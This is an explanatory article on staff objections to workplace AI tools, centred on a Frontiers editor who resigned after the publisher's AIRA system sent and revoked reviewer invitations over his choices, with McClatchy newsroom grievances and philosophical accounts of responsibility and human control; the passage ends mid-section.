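# How publishers and AI labs handle staff objections to AI tools they cannot control

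## An editor's resignation and the ways staff can object

Publishers, newsrooms and AI companies use AI tools internally to pick reviewers for scientific papers, repackage reporters' stories, or write and check code. Sometimes a tool cancels, replaces or acts against a staff member's decision, which is called an override. Some staff then find that they lack a stop control, which is a working way to pause or switch off the tool for that case. People disagree about who should control these tools and what staff can usefully do when they object to one.

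On 10 June 2026 Michael Okun, an associate professor of neuroscience at the University of Nottingham, announced on social media that he had resigned as an associate editor of the journal *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience*. Its publisher, the Swiss company Frontiers, publishes more than 85,000 manuscripts a year in 222 journals, according to its *Innovation and AI* page. Okun complained that the company's AI system had overridden his choice of reviewers and that the journal's staff had told him they could not turn it off.

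When researchers submit a paper to a journal, the journal assigns it to a handling editor, an academic who works in or near the field. If the paper looks sound enough, the editor invites other specialists, called peer reviewers or referees, to report on whether its methods and conclusions hold up. Most article types at Frontiers need endorsements from two referees. The editor then accepts the paper or recommends that the section's chief editor reject it. The "final say" is the formal right to make that last decision, whatever any software did earlier.

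Frontiers prints the handling editor's name on the published article. In its *Review guidelines for editors*, the company tells editors that by accepting a paper they are "publicly certifying the publication as a valid scholarly contribution". An editor rarely knows enough to check every method in a paper alone, so the reliability of that certification depends largely on the reviewers.

Frontiers has used AI since 2018 to help its editors find and invite those reviewers. The system at issue, the company's Artificial Intelligence Review Assistant (AIRA), is a family of tools. Some check manuscripts for copied text or missing ethics statements, and others help find reviewers.

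### The Okun case

The fullest account is *Neuroscience journal editor resigns over automation concerns*, which the neuroscience news site The Transmitter published on 17 June 2026 after interviewing Okun. In early May the journal asked him to handle a manuscript on the dynamics of neuronal networks, and he invited around half a dozen potential reviewers. Before any of them had accepted, AIRA began inviting other researchers. Two of those researchers accepted, but Okun judged that neither had any relevant expertise.

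When Okun raised the problem with Frontiers, he was told to ignore AIRA's invitations and keep looking for reviewers himself. He did, but when one of his experts accepted, AIRA revoked all his other invitations. This was the deal-breaker for Okun, who called it "just inconceivable" that an expert he had chosen himself could lose an invitation within hours of receiving it.

Before resigning, Okun emailed the editorial office and then met with its staff to ask them to turn off the AI assistant. They told him that this was not possible and, by his account, made vague promises of future improvements. He resigned, writing that he had "no intention of attaching my name to it". This account comes from Okun's own announcement, much of which another researcher reproduced in NeuroDojo's *Frontiers bypasses editors for algorithms* (2026).

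Okun objects to software making the choices while a person is named as responsible for the result, not to automation itself. He told The Transmitter that using large language models to find outside experts is a good idea, so long as the human editor has a say. He would even accept a journal with no human editing, provided the publisher disclosed it and did not "just slap someone's name on it".

### What Frontiers disputes

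Frederick Fenter, the chief executive editor of Frontiers, responded in a statement to The Transmitter. He said that editors can pause reviewer invitations at any stage and that nobody had made this clear to Okun. Editors can also see every recommendation before an invitation goes out, choose whom to invite and in what order, and add or remove reviewers at any point. Fenter regretted Okun's bad experience and said Okun was still welcome to discuss it directly.

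Okun says the office refused to switch the tool off because it could not, while Fenter says a pause was available all along. Both statements could be accurate. The pause only stops invitations for one manuscript, and the staff may have been responding to a request to turn off the whole assistant. Or they may not have known about the pause. Okun also wrote in his announcement that he had stayed through earlier rounds of automation because an editor could still turn it off, so by his account, editors lost a control they once had. His emails with the office would probably settle the matter, but neither published account reproduces them.

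As of February 2026, Frontiers' *Review guidelines for editors* give editors a little control over automatic reviewer invitations, which the system sends in batches after the fifth day of peer review. Editors can see who is due to be invited in the coming days and remove names from the list. An editor who invites three reviewers within three days delays the next batch by three days. Editors can also ask staff for more time to assess a manuscript, but without such a request the automatic invitations go ahead.

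Under those rules, the first half of Okun's complaint seems to describe the system working as designed. Six invitations were enough to delay the software briefly, after which it would start inviting people whether or not he wanted the help. The rules also support Fenter's point that editors can remove names from the list in advance. But the passage on inviting reviewers describes a three-day postponement and doesn't mention a pause that an editor can use at any stage.

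The cancelled invitations are harder to explain. The guidelines describe a button that editors can use to revoke invitations that have gone unanswered too long, but their passages on inviting and revoking reviewers do not mention automatic cancellation of invitations an editor has sent. The software may close all open invitations once enough people have accepted. That would fit the order of events, since Okun's expert was the third person to accept, after the two Okun thought unqualified. This is only a guess, and Fenter did not address the cancellations in the statement as reported.

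Most likely, some way of pausing existed, either in the software or through certain staff, but Okun was not given it when he asked. Fenter concedes about that much in a statement. Even if the software can be paused, the person responsible has no working way to stop it if they have never heard of the control and the office denies having it.

Okun goes further and says the design is meant to remove human editors as far as possible so that the journal can publish more. Neither published account offers evidence that would test this. Fenter says each feature exists to save scientists' time, and cites quicker recruitment of reviewers and favourable ratings from editors and authors.

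It is unclear how often the system overrides editors. The Transmitter contacted dozens of editors named on the journal's website but did not say how many replied. Among those who did, only Shuzo Sakata, a professor of systems neuroscience at the University of Strathclyde, described an override similar to Okun's. He said that after he had decided to reject a manuscript, the system invited another reviewer without his permission. Frontiers requires the chief editor to confirm a rejection, so the manuscript may still have been formally open, but Sakata's account does not cover this. Several other editors said they had not had Okun's problems, though some added that they had not edited many papers for the journal. Two other neuroscientists complained that Frontiers often asks them to review or edit work far outside their fields, and one put the share of mismatched editing requests at 97 percent.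 Those complaints are evidence of poor matching rather than of the system overriding editors.

Fenter said that Frontiers was conducting an internal review to find where communication had broken down and to prevent a repeat. The review as described concerns what the staff told Okun. Fenter did not say that it would also consider whether the tool should be able to cancel an editor's invitations. No result appears to be public as of early December 2026. A November version of the company's *Innovation and AI* page repeats the general assurance that a person makes editorial decisions.

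### An earlier complaint from guest editors

Other editors had described this pattern at Frontiers before Okun did. In 2022, three researchers who study how science works published *Reflections on guest editing a Frontiers journal* on Leiden Madtrics, a Leiden University blog. iSchools' *Guest Editing for Frontiers* (2022) names them as Serge Horbach, Michael Ochsner and Wolfgang Kaltenbrunner. They had been among the guest editors of a six-article collection on change and innovation in peer review for *Frontiers in Research Metrics and Analytics*.

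The editors described an algorithm that assigned keywords to each submission, matched them against a database of potential reviewers, and contacted many people at once with a standard email. If the editors had not sent enough invitations of their own within three days, the system sent more, even during weekends, holidays and the summer break. The editors thought some papers ended up with reviewers who were not qualified to judge them. To get around the system, they had to exchange many emails with Frontiers staff, who had to retract invitations one by one. The editors also found that the staff could not always change key settings themselves.

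If staff could not change some settings in 2022, it is easier to believe that an office in 2026 would sincerely tell an editor like Okun that the software could not be switched off. But this is one group's report about one collection, and the software may well have changed by 2026.

The three-day figure also differs from the company's written guidelines. In its *Associate Editor Guidelines* (2021), Frontiers gave regular editors five days before "smart invitations" went out, promised more time to any editor who asked, and let editors revoke the algorithm's invitations. Guest editors may have had less time, or the rule may have differed between journals. By May 2026, the *Review guidelines for topic editors*, which cover guest editors, also gave five days, but their passage on automatic invitations omits the three-day postponement that regular editors can earn.

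The guest editors then wrote an editorial to introduce their collection, including two paragraphs that criticised the editorial process. Frontiers told them it would not publish the editorial unless they removed those paragraphs. The editors exchanged emails with several staff members, including the head of research integrity, and eventually had a video call with the chief executive editor. By their account, he agreed that such reflections were appropriate but thought an editorial was the wrong place for them and that the problems were specific to their collection. He promised to suggest a solution within a week. After four months and six reminders they had heard nothing, so they put the editorial online themselves as a preprint, without a journal, and wrote the blog post.

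### Voice and exit

The usual terms for choices like these come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked how firms and other organisations learn that they are getting worse, and found two mechanisms. Customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain to the management or anyone else who will listen, which he called voice. People who leave don't have to argue their case, but the manager has to guess why they left. Those who complain tell the manager what is wrong, though this takes effort and the manager can ignore them.

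Hirschman observed that exit and voice affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, tend to leave first. Loyalty, his third term, is whatever keeps such people in place long enough to try voice.

Hirschman also described members who cannot fully leave an organisation because its output still affects them after they go. For them, exit means resigning in protest and continuing to argue from outside. Okun fits this description fairly well. He stayed while he thought the automation was tolerable, complained by email and then in person, and left with a public statement of his reasons. As a neuroscientist, he will keep working in a field whose literature the journal helps to produce.

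### The options open to an objector

Most objections begin as internal complaints. How far a complaint gets depends on the escalation route, the set steps for passing it from the person who raises it to someone with the power to act. At Frontiers, the current *Associate editor guidelines* recommend a chatbot as the quickest way to reach the journal team, and list email addresses for questions about the review process, software faults and the editor's own role. They give no further step for an editor whose request the office has turned down.

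In its 2021 *Associate Editor Guidelines*, Frontiers promised editors independence over "content-related decisions" but kept discretion over its core policies, including those on plagiarism and conflicts of interest. An editor who complains can at least appeal to that principle of independence. The guidelines leave unclear whether choosing a reviewer is a content-related decision, though Okun would presumably say it is.

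Staff can object more formally through a union grievance, which is a complaint that the employer has broken the collective agreement. This agreement is the binding contract between employer and union on pay and working conditions. When the two sides cannot settle a grievance, many agreements send it to arbitration, a private hearing in which a neutral person decides whether the employer broke the contract.

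In the spring of 2026, the American newspaper chain McClatchy faced several grievances over its "content scaling agent", a tool built on Anthropic's Claude model that repackages reporters' published stories for particular audiences. According to *Fighting the Machine* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the grievances came from unions at the *Miami Herald*, the *Sacramento Bee*, the *Kansas City Star* and the *Idaho Statesman*, and from a guild representing several newsrooms in Washington State. They alleged that McClatchy had ignored contract clauses requiring advance notice of major technological changes. The reporters were angry about the use of their work and names, but the formal complaint was about notice because a grievance can address only what the contract covers.

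Some journalists object by withholding their bylines, which means they keep doing their jobs but don't allow the employer to print their names on the product. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that more than 30 union members at the *Sacramento Bee* told management on 27 March 2026 that they would withhold their bylines from stories the tool produced. On 1 April the paper's executive editor met union leaders and reaffirmed that reporters' names would not go on such stories, according to The Washington Times (2026). In Hirschman's terms this falls somewhere between voice and exit, since reporters withdraw their names but keep their jobs. Withholding bylines does not stop the employer from using the tool, and the *Bee* kept running the stories with an editor's name and a note about AI assistance.

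The fourth course is to report outside the organisation. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, internally or externally, to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator. It carries the risk of retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or legal threats. Telling the public is a looser version of the same step, and both Okun and the guest editors took it after the internal route failed. For academic journals, another option is the Committee on Publication Ethics, a membership body that sets standards for publishers and can look into complaints about its members, generally after the complainant has gone through the publisher's own procedure.

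The last option is resignation, which can be partial or complete. Sakata no longer accepts requests to handle papers, but he still appeared on the journal's website when The Transmitter enquired. Okun gave up the title and publicly explained why. Maurine Montagnat, a former Frontiers editor who commented under the Leiden Madtrics post, quit at an editorial meeting in 2018 or 2019 so that the other editors would hear the reasons, which included an unexplained rise in author fees. Sometimes whole boards resign together. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reported in June 2026 that its running list of mass resignations at journals had more than 50 entries. It also reported that week that the editors of a semantics journal had resigned after what they called an ultimatum from the publisher and were starting a new journal.

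### Who can use which

An academic editor such as Okun typically does the work alongside a university post and draws no salary from the publisher, which makes it easier to resign. Okun lost a title and some influence over his field's journals but kept his income. Editors in this position have few other ways to object. They normally have no union to file a grievance and no collective agreement for the publisher to break, and laws that protect employees from retaliation may not cover volunteers. Withholding their names is also difficult, because Frontiers prints the handling editor's name on every article the editor accepts. An editor who wants to keep it off has to stop handling papers, which tends to amount to resigning.

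An employed journalist who resigns loses a salary, in an industry that has been cutting jobs for years. But employed journalists also have more ways to object without leaving, at least where there is a union contract. McClatchy uses the same AI tool in newsrooms with and without one. At the *Sacramento Bee*, whose union ratified an agreement with AI provisions in February 2026, reporters can keep their names off the AI-generated versions of their stories. At the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which has no union, those versions carry the reporter's name with a line about AI assistance. CJR reports that a McClatchy executive said the company will use reporters' bylines wherever a contract does not forbid it.

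Staff with a union contract can still feel pressure to accept AI tools. Reporters at the unionised *Idaho Statesman* worry that if they refuse to sign AI-generated stories, they will fall behind in page views, which their managers track. Organised staff can also stop work, as journalists at the investigative newsroom ProPublica did for a day in April 2026 after more than two years of contract talks partly about AI.

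Staff without a newsroom union can do little of this. In the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, an anonymous newsroom manager in the Philippines, who is also a director of the national journalists' union, said that bargaining power there belongs to unions at individual employers. Few such unions exist, and the manager's own newsroom has none. The national union can only issue statements and recommend policies.

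Employment law covers employees of AI companies, and some have more specific protection if they work for a frontier developer, some laws' term for a company that trains the most capable models using more than a set amount of computing power. California, for example, protects some of these employees when they report catastrophic dangers. But few employees of AI companies belong to a union, so most can't use grievances or arbitration under a collective agreement. Except on research papers, their names seldom appear on their work, so they can rarely object by withholding them.

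The main asset of engineers at AI labs is knowledge that outsiders do not have, and confidentiality agreements limit how they may use it. Other companies want their skills, but leaving can be expensive because a good part of their pay often comes as shares that they earn over several years and may forfeit if they go early. An engineer who thinks an internal tool is dangerous therefore depends more than Okun did on complaining internally, and has more to lose by taking the complaint outside the company.

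## The case for letting the organisation decide how its tools run

An editor like Okun considers one paper and who is fit to judge it, but the publisher has to find reviewers for every paper it receives, keep authors from waiting for months, and catch people who send fake research to many journals at once. Those who favour central control therefore think the publisher should decide how its software runs. An editor who opts out makes an author wait longer and leaves a gap in checks that are supposed to cover every paper.

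Frontiers' executives have not put it that bluntly. Fenter told The Transmitter that editors "retain full discretion over whether to use automated suggestions", so he doesn't argue against an opt-out. Elena Vicario, Frontiers' director of research integrity, comes closer in Research Information's *Frontiers issues AI guidance spanning full publishing lifecycle*, where she argues that publishers "should not present roadblocks to AI adoption but roadmaps". The company also tells editors that AIRA's quality checks "would be impossible at scale through human effort alone". The rest of the argument comes from the general state of peer review.

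### Scarce reviewers and rising submissions

The best figures on reviewers come from ScholarOne, a manuscript submission system owned by the technology company Silverchair. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarises eight years of ScholarOne data. Researchers accepted 43 percent of invitations to review in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024. The pool of reviewers grew by 54 percent, but the number of invitations more than doubled. Saver's *Future of peer review* reports that an editor now needs about 4.5 invitations to get one review, up from 2.3 in 2018. Silverchair calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who decline or never answer.

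Submissions are also rising fast. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that journals on ScholarOne, which Dahl runs, received 33 percent more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Submissions to the smallest journals, which tend to depend on volunteers and part-time editors, rose 81 percent. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections, which editors make without sending the paper to reviewers, rose 72 percent, while all decisions rose 43 percent. Dahl takes this as a rough sign that quality is falling, though the data can't show how much of the growth is low-effort work written with AI.

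A rough calculation shows why a publisher might not want to wait for its editors. Suppose each person invited has a 22 percent chance of accepting, independently of the others. Six invitations, about as many as Okun sent, would produce 1.3 reviewers on average, with only about a 39 percent chance of getting at least the two that most Frontiers articles need. An editor who sends six emails and waits will usually have to send more, which delays the authors.

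But the 22 percent is an average over all kinds of invitation, and Silverchair found that acceptance rates vary greatly between them. The methods editors use most to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates, while existing relationships produce the best results. The most common reason reviewers gave for accepting, at 36 percent, was that they knew the editor who asked. An editor's own invitation to a colleague is therefore probably worth several automated ones. Emailing strangers in batches may also worsen the shortage if people who receive many poorly matched requests stop reading them.

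The shortage of reviewers is a good reason to let software help find them, but a weaker reason to let it send the invitations. There is also a reasonable argument for cancelling open invitations once a paper has enough reviewers, because another expert's time is better spent on a different paper. But that argument holds only if the people who have already accepted are competent to review the paper, which Okun doubted.

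Other publishers' software leaves more of the choice with the editor. ScholarOne now shows editors why its matching tool recommends each reviewer (Silverchair, *Prophy Brings Explainable Reviewer Matching to ScholarOne Manuscripts*, October 2026).

### What AIRA does

The tools in the AIRA family differ in how much they can do without an editor.

The quality checks run on every submission. Frontiers described them in *Getting to know AIRA* (2025), a mock interview with the software. AIRA started with six checks in 2018 and now runs more than 40 in under two minutes. They look for problems such as copied text, missing ethics statements, manipulated images and duplicate submissions. A set of 15 smaller checks looks for signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or worthless papers to researchers who need publications. When a check finds something, the company's integrity staff or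 the editor looks into it. When staff discover a new kind of fraud, they teach the software to recognise it.

AIRA also searches a database of researchers and suggests reviewers. The editor can ignore these suggestions, but the automatic invitations go out unless the editor intervenes. Reviewers also have an optional chat assistant, which Frontiers describes in *AIRA Review Guide*. They can ask it to summarise the manuscript, extract its claims or look for gaps.

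Central control is easiest to defend for the quality checks. A paper mill may send similar manuscripts to dozens of journals, and an editor who sees only one of them cannot spot the pattern. Dishonest editors would also be the most likely to switch the checks off if they could.

Honest editors may not use the checks either. *Strategic Insights Into Editor Engagement With AI-Assisted Tools*, a study by Waymouth, Slater and colleagues at Frontiers, examines an AI-assisted ethics check that the company introduced in 2022. Either the handling editor or the editorial office could resolve it. The share that editors resolved fell from 40 percent in September 2022 to 20 percent in November 2023, and the office dealt with the rest. In a later survey, a third of editors said they did not know the check existed. Among those who had left it alone on at least some papers, 67 percent said they expected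 the office to do it. Some of them might have done the work if they had known nobody else would, but a publisher that left ethics checks entirely to its editors would still be taking a real risk.

That study also makes Fenter's account of the Okun case more believable. If a third of the editors surveyed had never heard of a check introduced two years earlier, many could also be unaware that they can pause invitations. Waymouth and colleagues concluded that editors disengage when a publisher introduces AI tools without enough training and support. By that standard, Frontiers can't put all the blame on an editor who doesn't use a control.

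The case for a central chat assistant is mostly about confidentiality. Silverchair found that 53 percent of reviewers use AI for peer review tasks, most of them without guidance from the publisher. In a Frontiers survey summarised by NISO (2026), reviewers most often used AI to write their reports. If publishers offer nothing, some reviewers will presumably paste unpublished manuscripts into public chatbots. Frontiers forbids this and offers a tool that keeps the text on its own systems.

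The organisation has a weaker case for controlling automatic invitations, which save time but don't catch fraud or protect confidential text. An editor who pauses them delays one paper. That matters to its authors, but it doesn't weaken the checks on anyone else's work.

### The rule that humans decide

Frontiers lists the six pillars of its AI governance framework on its *Artificial intelligence* page: transparency and accountability, AI literacy, ethics and integrity guardrails, equity of access, feedback from researchers, and policy leadership. The company says it drew on standards from bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. Its "BE WISE" guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers includes "permission-to-proceed" checkpoints. Before using AI for a task, people are meant to consider its impact, who oversees it, what they may put into it and how they will verify the output. If they can't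 meet the conditions, they should keep AI to low-impact tasks or do without it.

The principle most directly relevant to Okun's complaint, "AI flags, humans decide", appears on the company's *Technology and platforms* page. Frontiers calls this rule non-negotiable and says it applies to manuscript screening, scope classification and fraud detection. It suits those tasks well. For example, the software marks a suspicious image, and a person decides whether anything is wrong.

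The argument for letting the organisation decide is much harder to apply to automatic invitations. When AIRA invites a researcher who accepts, the paper has a new reviewer, and the editor may simply not have objected in time. When the software withdraws an invitation that the editor sent, it reverses the editor's decision.

Frontiers could reply that the important decision is whether to publish. Fenter told The Transmitter that "accept and reject decisions always rest with a human editor, without exception", and Okun has not claimed that AIRA accepted a paper. Editors can also correct a bad choice of reviewer before that decision. Under the *Review guidelines for editors*, they can remove a reviewer by clicking a cross next to the name, ask for a fuller report, or invite more reviewers. Okun could presumably have removed the two reviewers he thought unqualified.

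This is a serious point in the company's favour, because most of the software's mistakes in choosing reviewers can be reversed. A cancelled invitation is harder to put right, because an expert whose invitation is cancelled after a few hours may well ignore the next one. Experiments have also tested how much difference a human's final decision makes once software has shaped the earlier steps.

### What the company's figures measure

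Fenter gave The Transmitter three figures in defence of automation. The average time to find willing reviewers had fallen 30 percent in a year, 80 percent of handling editors found automation helpful and said it sped up the assignment of reviewers, and 94 percent of authors rated their experience of peer review as good or excellent.

Given the shortage of reviewers, a 30 percent cut in a year is impressive. But the figure measures how quickly people agree to review, not whether they know the subject. The two reviewers whose expertise Okun doubted would have improved the average. It is also unclear how much of the fall is due to the automatic invitations, since Frontiers was using AI to find reviewers long before it introduced them and may have changed other things in the past year.

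The 80 percent covers automation in general, so it may include editors who like the plagiarism check but dislike the automatic invitations. The figure also describes handling editors, so it probably leaves out people who resigned because of the software. Fenter did not say how many editors answered. When Waymouth and colleagues surveyed Frontiers editors about the ethics check, 16 percent replied.

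Authors can judge whether the process was quick and polite and whether the comments helped them. They are less able to tell whether a reviewer missed a serious error, and few complain that a review was too lenient. It would also help to know whether the 94 percent includes authors whose papers Frontiers rejected.

Frontiers probably already has the data for a better test. It requires handling editors to rate each reviewer's report from one to five stars before they accept or reject a paper, and it keeps the ratings for internal use. It could compare the ratings of reviewers invited by the software with those of reviewers chosen by editors, and count how often editors remove each kind. No such comparison appears to be public, so the figures support the claim that automation makes peer review faster but don't show whether it finds suitable reviewers.

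### Whether publishers are ready to govern AI

Central control also depends on the organisation being good at it. The Society for Scholarly Publishing, a trade and professional association, surveyed 563 people in the field for its 2026 AI Pulse Check. *Scholarly publishers race to govern AI as use outpaces readiness* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) reports that the survey found widespread use of AI but limited preparedness. The main obstacles were ethical and legal questions, data privacy and security, and a lack of expertise and staff.

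This survey covers opinion across many kinds of organisation, and it can't show how well any one of them governs its tools. Frontiers is likely better prepared than most, since it builds its own software and has written rules for it. But in the Okun case, its office and its chief executive editor appeared to disagree about what an editor could stop.

An organisation's poor preparation isn't necessarily a reason to leave decisions to individuals, who have even less expertise and no view of the whole system. Tomorrow's Publisher also reports Gregory Simmons's advice that publishers separate the tasks AI may assist with, the outputs a person must check, and the decisions that must stay with an accountable person, then build permissions, monitoring and audit trails into the workflow. A publisher could do all of this centrally. If Frontiers had reserved the choice of reviewers for an accountable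 person, it would still control the software, but the software could not cancel an editor's invitation by itself.

### If AI writes better reviews than people

A more radical argument for central control is that human reviewers are no longer the best judges of a paper. The strongest evidence for this is King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), a Harvard working paper released on 22 October.

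The sample was 124 manuscripts with 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. They came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. The reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated theirs as high or very high quality.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no other tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. To avoid having a model grade its own work, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if the model preferred it both times. Three former journal editors also judged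 ten pairs without knowing that one of the reviews came from an AI.

King and Worthington report that the AI reviews ranked higher than the human ones in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, both overall and in every area of comparison. When GPT-5.5 could also see the full manuscript, it ranked the AI review higher in at least 132 of 134 pairs. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the former editors chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones and cited no invented sources. They still ranked higher when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

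Erz (2026) collects several objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, a language model wrote the criteria for comparing the reviews, and the three editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The last objection is the most worrying, because a non-specialist might be persuaded by a thorough, well-written review that misses the main problem. Yet Erz accepts that language models are excellent reviewers and uses them on drafts.

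Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. In *CMU Paper Reviewer*, where scientists judged each comment in a review separately, the older model GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6 percent of papers. Together, these results suggest that a leading model now gives authors better feedback than most human reviewers, at least on quantitative papers.

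That still wouldn't justify what happened to Okun's invitations. King and Worthington compared written reviews, whereas AIRA was choosing people to invite. A model could write an excellent review of a paper on neuronal networks while a different system, matching manuscripts to a database, invited the wrong neuroscientists. The rapidPeer reviews also had a different purpose. Editors need help judging whether a paper meets a journal's standard, but the service tells its reviewers not to focus on that and asks them to help authors improve a draft.

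Good AI reviews are a reason to include one with each submission, and perhaps to ask fewer people to review. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. King and Worthington suggest that journals could require authors to submit an AI review, made with the journal's official prompt, and a letter explaining where they disagree with it. As Turner describes the proposal, an editor would read both, call in human reviewers for hard cases and make the decision.

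None of this requires the software to act without telling the editor. Even if the publisher's system chooses better than Okun, it can notify him before it cancels his invitation, which takes very little effort. Without that notice, he may think an expert is considering the paper when nobody is, and his name will certify the result.

A publisher that wants complete control could instead run the process itself and say so. Okun told The Transmitter that he would accept that. Nobody could then complain that the software had overridden an editor, because there would be no editor. But Frontiers would lose the named academic who vouches for each article, which is a large part of what distinguishes a journal from a website that posts papers. The company promises to identify its AI features clearly to authors, editors and reviewers. To meet Okun's condition, it would also have to tell readers, because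 they see the editor's name on the article.

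## The case that whoever answers for the work must be able to stop the tool

An editor's name on an article can reassure readers only if the editor had some power over the review. Some people conclude that whoever answers for the work must be able to stop the tool. Their argument has three steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could know about and control.
2. Frontiers holds the handling editor responsible for a paper's review, and prints the editor's name on the article.
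3. So the editor needs a stop control over software that changes the review. If the publisher will not provide one, it should take the name off.

Okun's condition for accepting such software is slightly weaker, since a publisher could give editors a say in its choices without giving them a stop control. But he asked the office for a stop control and resigned when he didn't get one.

### Managers and the control condition

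The argument starts from Aristotle's view that we should not blame people for what they did under force or through ignorance they could not help. One objection is that managers often answer for things they do not control directly. A newspaper editor may have to answer for a libel in a reporter's story, and a factory director for an accident on a night shift. If they can answer for work they never saw, perhaps Okun can answer for reviewers he did not pick.

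But managers usually have a good deal of indirect control. The factory director hires the foremen, sets the safety rules and can shut down the line, and we blame a director who neglects those powers. Okun did not choose AIRA, could not change its settings and, as far as anyone had told him, could not pause it. The director's position is much more like that of Frontiers' executives than Okun's.

People can also answer for something without being at fault. A company may have to pay for an injury from a defective product even if it was careful, and a minister may resign over a civil servant's mistake. The law tends to place liability without fault on whoever can pay and can reduce the risk. In academic publishing that is normally the publisher, since the editor is often a volunteer.

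A better objection is that people can agree to answer for things they don't control, as when someone guarantees a friend's loan. An editor who has read the current guidelines, knows that the software will send invitations after a few days, and still takes on papers has accepted some of that risk. This is a fair point against editors who know the rules and stay, but it doesn't fit Okun very well, because he says he put up with earlier automation on the understanding that an editor could turn it off.

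The first step therefore holds in a weaker form. To blame someone fairly, we need to show that they had some direct or indirect power over the result and could reasonably have known to use it.

### What the editor's name certifies

The second step depends on what the editor is responsible for. Frontiers tells editors that when they accept a paper, they certify that it is a valid contribution. They aren't certifying that they chose the reviewers. An editor who distrusts the reviews can refuse to accept the paper, and perhaps that is all the control an editor needs, since judges also answer for their verdicts without choosing the witnesses.

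However, the editor's final say is only as good as the reviews behind it. If the wrong person reviews the statistics and finds nothing wrong, the editor can reject the paper but has no reason to. Frontiers also expects its editors to remove unsuitable reviewers and rate each report, which makes little sense unless editors are partly responsible for the quality of the reviewers. So the second step seems right about reviewer selection, at least at Frontiers.

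The third step overlooks options besides giving the editor a stop control or removing the editor's name. The publisher could print a more exact credit, stating that the editor made the decision and software invited the reviewers. It could also ask the editor to approve each automatic invitation, or let the editor reverse a cancellation. Any of these would answer much of the complaint, though a way to pause the tool on one manuscript is probably the simplest, and Frontiers says it already has one.

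The argument gives editors the right to switch off software that reverses their decisions, but not tools that only add information, such as a plagiarism check.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have worried for some time that nobody can fairly answer for what some machines do. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He observed that we normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does, because the operator knows how it behaves and can control it. If it goes wrong despite correct use, we hold the manufacturer responsible.

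Matthias argued that the traditional way of assigning responsibility fails for machines that keep learning while in use. Their behaviour depends on what they have encountered since they were made, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict it in detail. Someone who cannot predict a machine's behaviour does not fully control it and so, on the usual view, does not deserve the blame for it. He thought these machines too useful for society to give up, which leaves harms for which no person is responsible in the traditional sense.

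Frontiers may have a small gap of this kind. If AIRA's matching relies on machine learning, its developers may be unable to predict whom it will pick for a given paper. But they can foresee that some picks will be poor, which is reason enough to let an editor check them first.

The rest of the Okun case hardly needs Matthias's theory. Somebody at Frontiers decided that invitations would go out after a set number of days, and probably also when the software would withdraw the open ones. Ordinary rules like these are predictable and the company can change them, so it can answer for them.

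### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened.

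One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts concentrated on the operators' errors. Elish found a similar pattern after the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a crew with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude lost control. More of the discussion was about the pilots' mistakes than about how years of automation had left them unprepared.

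Okun's experience has something in common with the misleading light. The office told him to ignore AIRA's invitations and carry on. The software may have later cancelled his own invitations because enough people had accepted. This is a guess, but if it is right, AIRA's invitations were affecting his all along and the advice was wrong.

But Elish was describing blame after a failure, and Okun left before any failure happened. No bad paper came out under his name, and the public criticism fell on Frontiers. Fenter also accepted that nobody had made the pause clear to Okun, so the company hardly used him as a crumple zone. The risk is to editors who stay. If one of them accepts a flawed paper on the advice of a reviewer the software chose, readers will see the editor's name but won't know how the reviewer was chosen.

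### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), published in a Frontiers journal, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the kind of control that would prevent such problems. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep such control but few could define it. The paper proposes two conditions for it.

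The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts those reasons depend on. A weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian fails this condition no matter who launched it. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one of the system's designers or users to understand what it can do and to recognize that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

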